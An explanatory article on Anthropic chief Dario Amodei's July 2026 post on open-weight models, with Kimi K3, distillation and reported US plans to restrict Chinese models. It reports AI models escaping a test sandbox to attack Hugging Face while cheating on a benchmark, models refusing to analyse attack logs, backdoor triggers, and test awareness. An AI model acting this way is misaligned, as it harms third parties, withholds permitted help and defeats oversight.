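# Dario Amodei's July 2026 statement that Anthropic never advocated banning open-weight models

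## Open-weight models and the events of July 2026

On 27 July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published a short policy statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. The statement made news because US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and dozens of technology companies had just signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models that stay on its own or its partners' servers, had not signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), it was the only frontier lab (a developer of models at or near the highest capability of the day) to decline. Critics, among them the outside White House adviser David Sacks,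 accused the company of using safety as a pretext for protecting its business. Amodei denied wanting protection from competitors. He backed controls on chip exports to China, action against the large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### What people can do with downloaded weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside that function. During training, a computer processes an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to those numbers to improve the outputs. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for, and they are just data that can be stored on a disk. The weights of Kimi K3, the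 Chinese model that set off the July dispute, total 1.56 terabytes (Simon Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

A customer of a closed model never gets the weights. The customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the developer can log or refuse the request, close the account, or change or retire the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without telling anyone, keep the same version for as long as they like, study its internal workings, or fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. A hospital might run a model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building. Someone else might fine-tune a model to remove its refusals to help with a cyberattack, and the developer could neither see that happening nor take the weights back.

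In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a widely used public library of models, turned to open models that it could run itself to analyse the logs of an attack on its production systems. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into those systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models had refused to analyse the logs on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

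Very few individuals own the hardware to run the biggest open-weight models. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI computation. Many users will instead rent the model from a hosting company. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Open weights give these users a choice of host, so an American business can use a Chinese model on American servers without sending data to China.

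People often call open-weight models open source, usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text from which a programmer can rebuild the program, and a licence to use and change it for any purpose. Open weights are more like the finished program. The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines them as parameters available for use, inspection and fine-tuning without the full training code or datasets. An outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on.

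The licence may add limits of its own. Moonshot AI lets most people use K3 freely, but a business that sells access to the model as a service must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A large American cloud company that has downloaded K3 therefore still needs an agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to the model. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

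### Training compute, export controls and distillation

Much of the July argument was about how a developer gets a powerful model in the first place, whether or not it then publishes the weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters active on each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Capability rises fairly predictably with compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and regulators use compute as a rough gauge of capability. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI set their classification threshold at 10²³ FLOP, as PPC Land reported.

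Export controls are government rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require a licence to do so. The United States applies them to the advanced chips used to train AI models and to the equipment for making those chips. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, and trading controlled goods or technology with them requires a licence.

Distillation means training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the "teacher"). *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) explains the textbook version, in which the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words, say 90% for one and 8% for another. An outsider using a closed model through its public service usually gets only the finished text and trains on that. Distillation takes far less compute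 than training from scratch, so it appeals to any company short of chips. Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over industrial-scale distillation, which is large, covert distillation of another company's model against its terms, often through many fake accounts.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July, opened it to users the same day, and promised the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the nearest open competitor, has 1.6 trillion, and Moonshot's K2 had 1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model*.

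K3 uses only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model: nearly every layer contains 896 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network selects 16 of them for each token. Including the parts that every token passes through, about 104 billion parameters are active per token, or under 4% of the total, by the figures in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. K3 therefore does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, but the machine must still hold all the parameters in memory, which is one reason a desktop computer can't run it. Moonshot also claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, roughly the capability it gets from each unit of compute.

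Outsiders could not check Moonshot's description of the design until the files became public eleven days later. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes the 93-layer structure based on the released configuration, and its description agrees with Moonshot's.

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, which is 30% of the list price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 50 to 60% of that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* shows that K3 is priced the same as Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 and at three to four times what Moonshot charged for its predecessor, K2.6. Some early claims about price were therefore far too low for K3. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin, interviewed for DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), described Chinese models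 as "priced at 1/10 of US frontier".

Token prices can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens on the same task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best model weeks earlier. K3 was therefore about 10% cheaper per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model.

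Moonshot conceded in its announcement that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Artificial Analysis (2026) independently ranked K3 third on its composite Intelligence Index.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $3 / $15 | $10 / $50 | $5 / $30 | The Decoder |
| Intelligence Index (composite) | 57 | 60 | 59 | The Decoder |
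| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | Moonshot AI |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | Moonshot AI |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | Moonshot AI |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | Moonshot AI |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | Moonshot AI |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | Moonshot AI |

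Some of K3's wins need qualification. On SWE-Marathon, Anthropic's safeguards passed work from 35% of Fable 5's tasks to a weaker model, which Moonshot acknowledges in its notes may have lowered Fable's score. Test conditions also differed because Moonshot ran the models in different agent software.

On Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Developers there preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and K3 tied GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

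K3 also had obvious weaknesses. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, it answered more questions correctly than K2.6, but its hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes up an answer, rose from 39% to 51%. Artificial Analysis (2026) timed it at 56 minutes per task on a test of long office assignments, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government evaluators found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

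So K3 was close behind the two best American models and about level with the models they had just replaced. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS NewsHour segment by Bennett and Hudgins that American companies were spending heavily on AI and looking for savings, and that some, including Airbnb, already relied on Chinese models. K3's launch rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown, Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026).

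### The sequence of events

- 16 July (Thursday): Moonshot announces Kimi K3 and opens it to users, without the weights.
- 20 July (Monday): Unnamed sources tell the reporter of Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that momentum for a ban on Chinese models is growing again inside the administration.
- 22 July (Wednesday): Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions the same week, and China's embassy calls the claims "entirely unfounded".
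- 24 July (Friday): Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations publish an open letter against restrictions on open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).
- 25–26 July (the weekend): Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, add their names.
- 27 July (Monday): Moonshot publishes K3's weights.
- 27 July (Monday): Amodei publishes his post.

Accounts disagree on some of these dates. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) dates the post to Sunday, but PPC Land gives 27 July, a Monday, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* also says Monday. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* dates the release of the weights to 26 July, a day earlier than Willison does, though time zones may fully explain that difference.

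Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. The original letter carries 25 names. Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) reports 50 by early on 27 July, with neither Amazon nor Anthropic among them. PPC Land counted 77 and mistakenly gave that as the number on the day the letter was published.

The White House's AI framework, released by 5 August, took a hands-off approach to open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that left the administration's policy on Chinese models undecided.

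## What Amodei's post of 27 July 2026 argues

In the post, published on Anthropic's website, Amodei denies that Anthropic ever advocated banning open-weight models. He then argues against a narrower measure, which would stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The steps below reconstruct his argument. He never states the first step, but his conclusion needs it.

1. A ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is worth having only if it reduces the most serious dangers to national security.
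2. The most serious danger is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them for permanent military superiority or deep repression of its own people.
3. That danger stays the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and whether or not American businesses use them.
4. So the ban does nothing about it.
5. The second danger is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems, meaning that they act on goals nobody intended.
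6. Open-weight models may make this second danger worse, because it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.
7. But the ban would bind only legitimate American businesses, and the attackers are unlikely to be among them.
8. So the ban does nothing about misuse or misalignment either.
9. The ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which Amodei says has never been his goal.
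10. The government should therefore drop the idea and adopt measures that do reduce the two dangers.

Steps 4 and 8 are weak. In both, Amodei has good reasons to think the ban misses the main problem, but he concludes that it has no effect at all. The unstated first step is also questionable, since officials might want a ban for lesser reasons he doesn't discuss, such as protecting customer data.

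### An authoritarian state with the strongest models

Both threats come from Amodei's earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). It asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A government that controlled such a system could direct swarms of armed drones, search everyone's communications for signs of disloyalty and tailor propaganda to each citizen. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. These dangers are why Amodei cares so much about who has the strongest model. He also thinks the lead could last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next and the country in front may pull further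 ahead.

If this is the danger, publishing models matters little, because a government that wanted permanent superiority would have every reason to keep its best model to itself. Amodei's example is a model that developers train in secret and give only to the People's Liberation Army, for drones, and the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. Restricting what American businesses download would not affect it. To show that the US government shares his worry, he quotes Vice President Vance and the intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment. Both passages express concern about rivals' progress in AI, but neither predicts that China will overtake the United States.

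A ban could still hurt the secret model indirectly, by costing Chinese labs money. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), points out that the makers of most leading Chinese models also sell access to them, and that open weights help win users. If American businesses had to stop using Kimi K3, Moonshot would lose customers and perhaps licensing deals with American hosting companies. It would then have less to spend on training its next model.

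How much that matters depends on chips. If a chip shortage limits what Chinese labs can train, as Amodei believes, extra money buys them little. But he also complains of "rampant smuggling" and other workarounds, and as long as those exist, money does buy computing power. He also can't easily argue that a commercial lab's income has nothing to do with the Chinese state. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of copying Claude's capabilities, and warned that foreign labs can feed such capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems.

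A ban would therefore probably reduce the first threat, but only slightly. Amodei gives no figure for Chinese labs' American revenue, and a ban would not affect their sales elsewhere. Masnick also expects restrictions to backfire, because developers would keep building the open ecosystem with non-American tools. The objection about revenue refutes Amodei's statement that use by American businesses is "certainly irrelevant", but it does not defeat his recommendation.

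### Misuse and misalignment

The January essay also explains how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Making one takes years of training, and people who complete it usually have careers and a lot to lose. Very few of them want to kill at random. Amodei fears that a model could coach a malicious person of average ability through weeks or months of laboratory work, fixing mistakes along the way. By mid-2025, he wrote, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

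Anthropic responded with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block outputs related to bioweapons. On some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the classifiers out. PPC Land reports that in a footnote to the July post, Amodei quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, as saying that once weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody monitors.

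As Amodei argues, the proposed ban would be almost useless against this kind of attacker, who would download the weights and ignore the law. But his reason covers only misuse, and the second threat also includes misalignment, which needs no bad actor. A bank could install a model and give it access to its systems without knowing that the model behaves badly in rare situations, or that someone has planted a hidden trigger in it. American companies would be less exposed to such flaws if they couldn't use Chinese models. According to PPC Land, the White House at one point considered a narrower rule with a similar purpose, which would have required any American company hosting a Chinese model to vouch for its security and answer for breaches.

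A legitimate American company has already caused this kind of harm. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) discusses the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for a test of their hacking ability. The models found a flaw in a proxy that supplied software packages to the test environment, used it to reach the internet, and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Those models were American and closed, though, so a ban on Chinese open weights would not have prevented the attack. The case exposes a gap in Amodei's reasoning, but it supports his proposal to test every powerful model over a ban based on nationality.

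He also treats American businesses only as users of models, though some of them are suppliers. Few attackers own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3, so many would have to rent the model from a hosting company, possibly an American one. A ban would close off the American hosts, but attackers could move to Moonshot's own service or to a host in another country, where American police would find it harder to get records, so the gain from a ban looks small.

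### What Amodei concedes

Amodei accepts that open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, that nobody can recall them once they are released, and that a ban would shield American AI companies, including Anthropic. He also agrees with much of what the industry letter says about access, competition and customers' control, and mainly disputes its claims about safeguards and about attackers and defenders. He denies that Anthropic has called for a ban, that he wants protection from competitors, and that open weights matter to the first threat.

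Nobody can check Amodei's motives from the text. His rejection of the ban is fairly weak evidence for what he says about his motives, because chip controls and action against distillation would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors.

Amodei's position on the extra risk of open weights is slightly inconsistent. He gives reasons to expect that risk, but then writes that testing should determine whether it exists and that nobody should decide in advance. Testers can find out what a model is able to do and how easily its safeguards can be removed, but they don't need a test to know that the developer can't take the weights back.

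He also calls open-weight models a "public good", provided they "don't have dangerous capabilities". Economists use the term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Downloadable weights come close to this definition. Amodei adds that they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. This is not quite true of K3 because of its licence terms for large hosting companies.

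The condition about dangerous capabilities matters much more. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. He estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the closed frontier. Frontier models already had such capabilities by the summer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity. If both are right, the most capable open-weight models will soon no longer fit Amodei's description of a public good, though smaller ones still will.

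### The three measures and the threats they address

Amodei proposes three measures in place of a ban:

- **Chip controls:** the United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and should crack down on smuggling, which would block the first threat directly and help indirectly with the second.
- **Action against distillation:** the government should deter industrial-scale distillation, so that Chinese labs cannot use American models to make up for missing chips, which again addresses the first threat.
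- **Mandatory testing:** developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to put them through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, which addresses the second threat.

Distillation fits this scheme less neatly than chips do. Amodei defines the first threat as an authoritarian state with *stronger* models than America's, but he says distillation can only bring China to within a few months of the United States, so by his own account it could never produce that threat alone. The post leaves out an argument from his January essay that helps explain why distillation still matters. In that essay, he wanted to hold autocracies back for a few years, to give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. If China is only a few months behind, there is hardly any buffer. Anthropic gave another reason in February,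 closer to the second threat, when it said that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Mandatory testing shares a weakness with the ban. An American law would not by itself stop a lab in Beijing from publishing untested weights, which an attacker anywhere could then download. Amodei writes that testing would therefore have to be global, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He cites the January essay as evidence that this may be possible. But in that essay he was hopeful only about cooperation on biological weapons, which dictatorships also fear, and called himself a sceptic about most other international cooperation on AI. The essay therefore gives little support to joint testing for cyber or alignment risks.

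Amodei also mentions research on modular training strategies that might make open-weight models safer. On 28 July Anthropic added a correction to the post, stating that this research was a collaboration with AE Studio.

### What has changed since January

Amodei says he laid out the two threats in January and has held these positions for many years. He also says that he and Anthropic have "consistently advocated" the three measures.

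The January essay mostly supports Amodei's account of the threats. It covers five kinds of risk. The first threat in the post corresponds to the misuse of AI for seizing power, and the second combines misuse for destruction with the risk of AI systems acting on their own. The ranking is also the same, since Amodei wrote in January that seizing power probably deserved substantially more worry than destruction. But his January list of those who might seize power included democracies and AI companies as well as the Chinese Communist Party, while the July post includes only authoritarian governments. Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic treats capability as dangerous only in the wrong state's hands, which fits the post better than the essay.

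The record on the three measures is more mixed. In his January essay, Amodei called for chip controls as perhaps the most important single action available, but he didn't mention distillation or open weights. He says anyone who has read his past writing should know that he doesn't regard bans on open models as useful, but readers couldn't have learned that from this essay.

Amodei had changed his mind about testing. In January he wanted to start with transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety practices, and add stricter rules as evidence of danger came in. He also warned against relying on pre-release tests to detect misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised during some of them that it was being tested. When researchers altered another model's internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse. By June Amodei thought the risks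 had clearly arrived and it was time for binding rules, including mandatory testing. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but the word "consistently" describes his support for chip controls much better than his support for mandatory testing. In the July post he also recommends alignment tests without repeating the January warning.

### "As a category"

Amodei opens by flatly denying that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. At the end he writes that the company is not advocating "a ban on open-weights models as a category". The words "as a category" narrow the denial. Such a ban would cover small, harmless models as well as K3. Someone can oppose it and still want the government to block a particular open-weight model, or all those above some level of capability.

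The post does not specify what should happen to a model that fails its safety tests, but Amodei's June essay said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks. Nobody can reverse the release of open weights, so the government would have to block an open model before publication.

A rule with identical wording for open and closed models could still affect them very differently. Suppose two developers build equally capable models, both able to help with serious cyberattacks. The developer of the closed model adds filters, watches for suspicious accounts, and passes the safety tests. The other developer adds the same filters but publishes the weights, so anyone who downloads them can remove the filters. If the testers judge the open model with its filters on, it passes and they miss the danger. It is more sensible to judge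 the model as an attacker could modify it, but every open-weight model of that strength would then fail, which would amount to a ban on open weights at the frontier until someone invents safeguards that survive modification.

Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues bluntly that advocating what amounts to a ban is advocating a ban. That goes too far as a description of Amodei's whole programme, because he speaks favourably of proposals that exempt less capable models entirely. But the complaint has force for the most powerful open-weight models. In an August post on X, quoted by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Amodei said he favoured rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. Rules that allowed only weaker open-weight models would also fit that description.

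## The reported US plans to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Amodei was arguing against a ban that nobody had formally proposed. Most of what the public knew about it came from an Axios report of 20 July that relied almost entirely on anonymous sources. Two of them, described only as close to the administration, listed four measures that officials had considered in 2025, all of which were blocked by colleagues who worried about stifling innovation. Some of those colleagues had since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and national security hawks had become more vocal. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

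The sources differed somewhat on what was happening in July. Axios wrote that Kimi K3 was reigniting the push for a ban, but none of the people it quoted said which of the four measures, if any, officials had revived. One source described a "slower and more durable" approach: rules on what the government buys, threats to use the Entity List, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Another said officials wanted to publicise possible security flaws in the models instead of banning them.

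The idea also predated K3's launch. On 8 July, more than a week earlier, Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was unhappy about American companies turning to Chinese models to cut costs.

### The four shelved measures

According to one of the sources close to the administration, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List. Anyone sending controlled goods, software or technology to a listed organisation must get a licence, which Commerce often refuses. Listing Moonshot, for instance, would make it harder for the company to buy American chips.

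A listing controls what people send to a company, and someone who downloads a published file sends the company nothing. Axios therefore overstated the legal effect when it wrote that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The Chinese developer Zhipu is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, and anyone can still download its weights. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* quotes the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as saying that his company runs GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model, in production. A listing would still deter cautious companies, whose lawyers often prefer to avoid listed firms.

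The same source said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office had considered issuing a security advisory about Chinese AI labs. An advisory is a published warning. It is not binding, but it influences people who would have to explain later why they ignored it, such as a bank's head of security.

The White House also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. A president can give orders to federal agencies, but needs a power granted by Congress to impose duties on private companies, and Axios does not identify one. It is also unclear whether "host" covered only companies that rent models to others or also a business running a model for itself. Either way, the guarantee would be very hard to give, because nobody can yet show that a model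 of K3's size, Chinese or American, is free of hidden behaviour.

The other source close to the administration told Axios that Commerce had circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025, based on its powers to secure domestic supply chains. The description fits rules that let Commerce block deals involving information technology from companies under Chinese jurisdiction, or attach conditions to them. In 2024 Commerce used these rules to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Such rules can bind American buyers directly, so this measure came closest to a ban. It would probably have been challenged in court, because the emergency-powers law behind the rules exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Commerce's restrictions on TikTok, and a company could argue that published weights are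 also informational materials.

The other three measures together could still have amounted to a de facto ban, meaning rules or pressure that stop companies using a product without formally forbidding it. If an American business rented K3 from an American host, the advisory would give the business's security department a reason to object. The liability order would give the host a reason to drop the model or charge far more for it. If Commerce listed Moonshot, the host's lawyers would have to check every technical exchange with the lab, and K3's licence already requires larger hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot. The business might still be allowed to download the weights and run them itself, but few businesses have 64 accelerators to spare, so most would buy an American model.

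That model would often be closed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. A restriction aimed at China would therefore deprive American companies of many of the strongest open-weight models, even if no official wanted to restrict open weights in general.

### Why downloaded weights are hard to ban

The government can get a closed model switched off very quickly because one company controls every copy. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

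Nobody is in that position with K3. Copies of popular open weights are available on public libraries such as Hugging Face and on file-sharing networks, and deleting one copy doesn't affect the others. A company that has the files can run them in a data centre with no internet connection, where Tom's Hardware points out that regulators have little means of seeing which model is in use. It could also host the model through a foreign subsidiary, but that is riskier because cloud providers have to check who their customers are and American export controls apply abroad.

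Modified models would make a ban even harder to enforce. Companies fine-tune a model on their own data, compress it, or distill it into a smaller one, and at some point it becomes hard to say whether the result is still Chinese. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor coding tool, on a version of Kimi, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A programmer using Cursor sees the name Composer. A ban would need to specify whether it covers every model with a Chinese ancestor, however distant. Such a broad rule could lead a company to break the law without knowing where its supplier's model came from, but a narrower one could let companies evade the ban by fine-tuning a model slightly and renaming it.

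A ban could still work against ordinary companies. Large businesses mostly obey the law, and they have auditors, staff who might report them, and contracts with a handful of cloud providers. K3 needs so much hardware that those providers are an obvious place to enforce a rule. A ban could not reach people who use small models or foreign servers, or who have no interest in obeying. This fits Amodei's complaint that the ban would bind legitimate businesses and miss the attackers.

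### How much American companies rely on Chinese models

The most quoted figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter. Reuters reported that the three models with the most tokens there in October 2026 were all Chinese. Chinese models had also taken more than 30% of American companies' tokens there in every week since 8 February, and up to 46%, according to CNBC figures cited in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang Weilan, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

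The OpenRouter numbers leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most customers do. But the numbers also leave out companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) claims that Chinese models account for most AI workloads worldwide, which goes well beyond what marketplace data can support.

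A model's share of tokens can also be very different from its share of spending. DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs $0.87 per million output tokens, while Claude Fable 5 costs $50. If all the Chinese tokens were V4-Pro output and all the others were Fable 5 output, the Chinese models' 46% of tokens would account for about 1.5% of spending. Real spending is less lopsided, because K3 costs much more than V4-Pro and most American models cost less than Fable 5. But American labs could lose a large share of tokens and still keep most of the revenue.

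Coinbase's chief executive said that using the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi had helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half while its token use rose sharply. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, though the company told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website let visitors search proposed regulations with an Alibaba model.

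Some well-known companies save significant money by using Chinese models for routine, high-volume work. Nobody knows how dependent the whole economy is on these models. The House Homeland Security Committee investigated for seven months, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, and its first finding was still that much of the use is hard to track.

### The security case and the replies

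The simplest worry is data exposure, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described in an order against DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. DeepSeek's servers are in China, it collects personal information when users create accounts, and Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems. A government employee who types a sensitive question into DeepSeek's app may therefore be sharing it with the Chinese government.

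This is a good argument against the app but not against the weights. A business can use an American host, as Airbnb says it does, without sending its prompts to China.

The usual concern is backdoors. A developer could train a model to behave well until it encounters a particular trigger, and then to write insecure code, for example. Running the model on one's own hardware does not prevent this. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies use their own infrastructure. The House committees also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. In principle that is right, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never try it.

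There is much less public evidence for planted backdoors. DHS writes that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the specific flaws it cites are in the company's iPhone app. Outsiders can examine open weights but not a closed model's, and a company can limit the damage by reviewing the code a model writes and restricting the systems it can access. That may be enough for a customer service agent, but the remaining doubt is a decent reason to use something else for software that runs a power grid.

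The House committees also warn about dependence, comparing Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees fear a repeat in which Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, American companies build on their models, and the terms get worse once switching has become expensive. They point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who doubts that the market will correct this, because companies and utilities will pick the lower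 price and ignore security.

The comparison with Huawei only partly works. Carriers needed Huawei for spare parts and updates, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running that version even if Beijing stops all future releases. Its model would slowly fall behind the competition, which is a smaller problem than a shutdown. The committees themselves say that replacing a model can take months, compared with years for the telecoms equipment. Their argument is stronger when they say that modified and renamed copies of a model are harder to find than a radio on a tower.

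Chinese commentators mostly respond by pointing to the drawbacks of restrictions. In the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang Yiyi (2026) quotes the trade researcher Zhou Mi, who argues that American companies benefit from the models and that restrictions would be hard to enforce. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Coinbase's experience and the problem of untraceable copies support it.

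American purchasing rules would not have stopped the break-ins mentioned in the House report, which hit several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### The administration's change of line

On Monday 20 July the news was about a possible ban on Chinese models, but by the end of the week senior officials were publicly complaining about covert distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of it, while writing that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already written on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for Chinese firms that steal in this way. Fedasiuk dates that threat to 21 July, the day before Kratsios's accusation.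 The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and a senior State Department official made similar accusations, according to Axios.

Basing the policy on theft, rather than on security risk or dependence, narrowed its targets from all Chinese models to those of companies that the government can accuse of stealing. It also meant that the policy would not target open weights as such. That suited an administration divided between people who wanted Chinese models out of American infrastructure and people who saw open models as a check on OpenAI and Anthropic. A named official had also revived the Entity List as an option, which confirms at least part of what the unnamed sources had told Axios.

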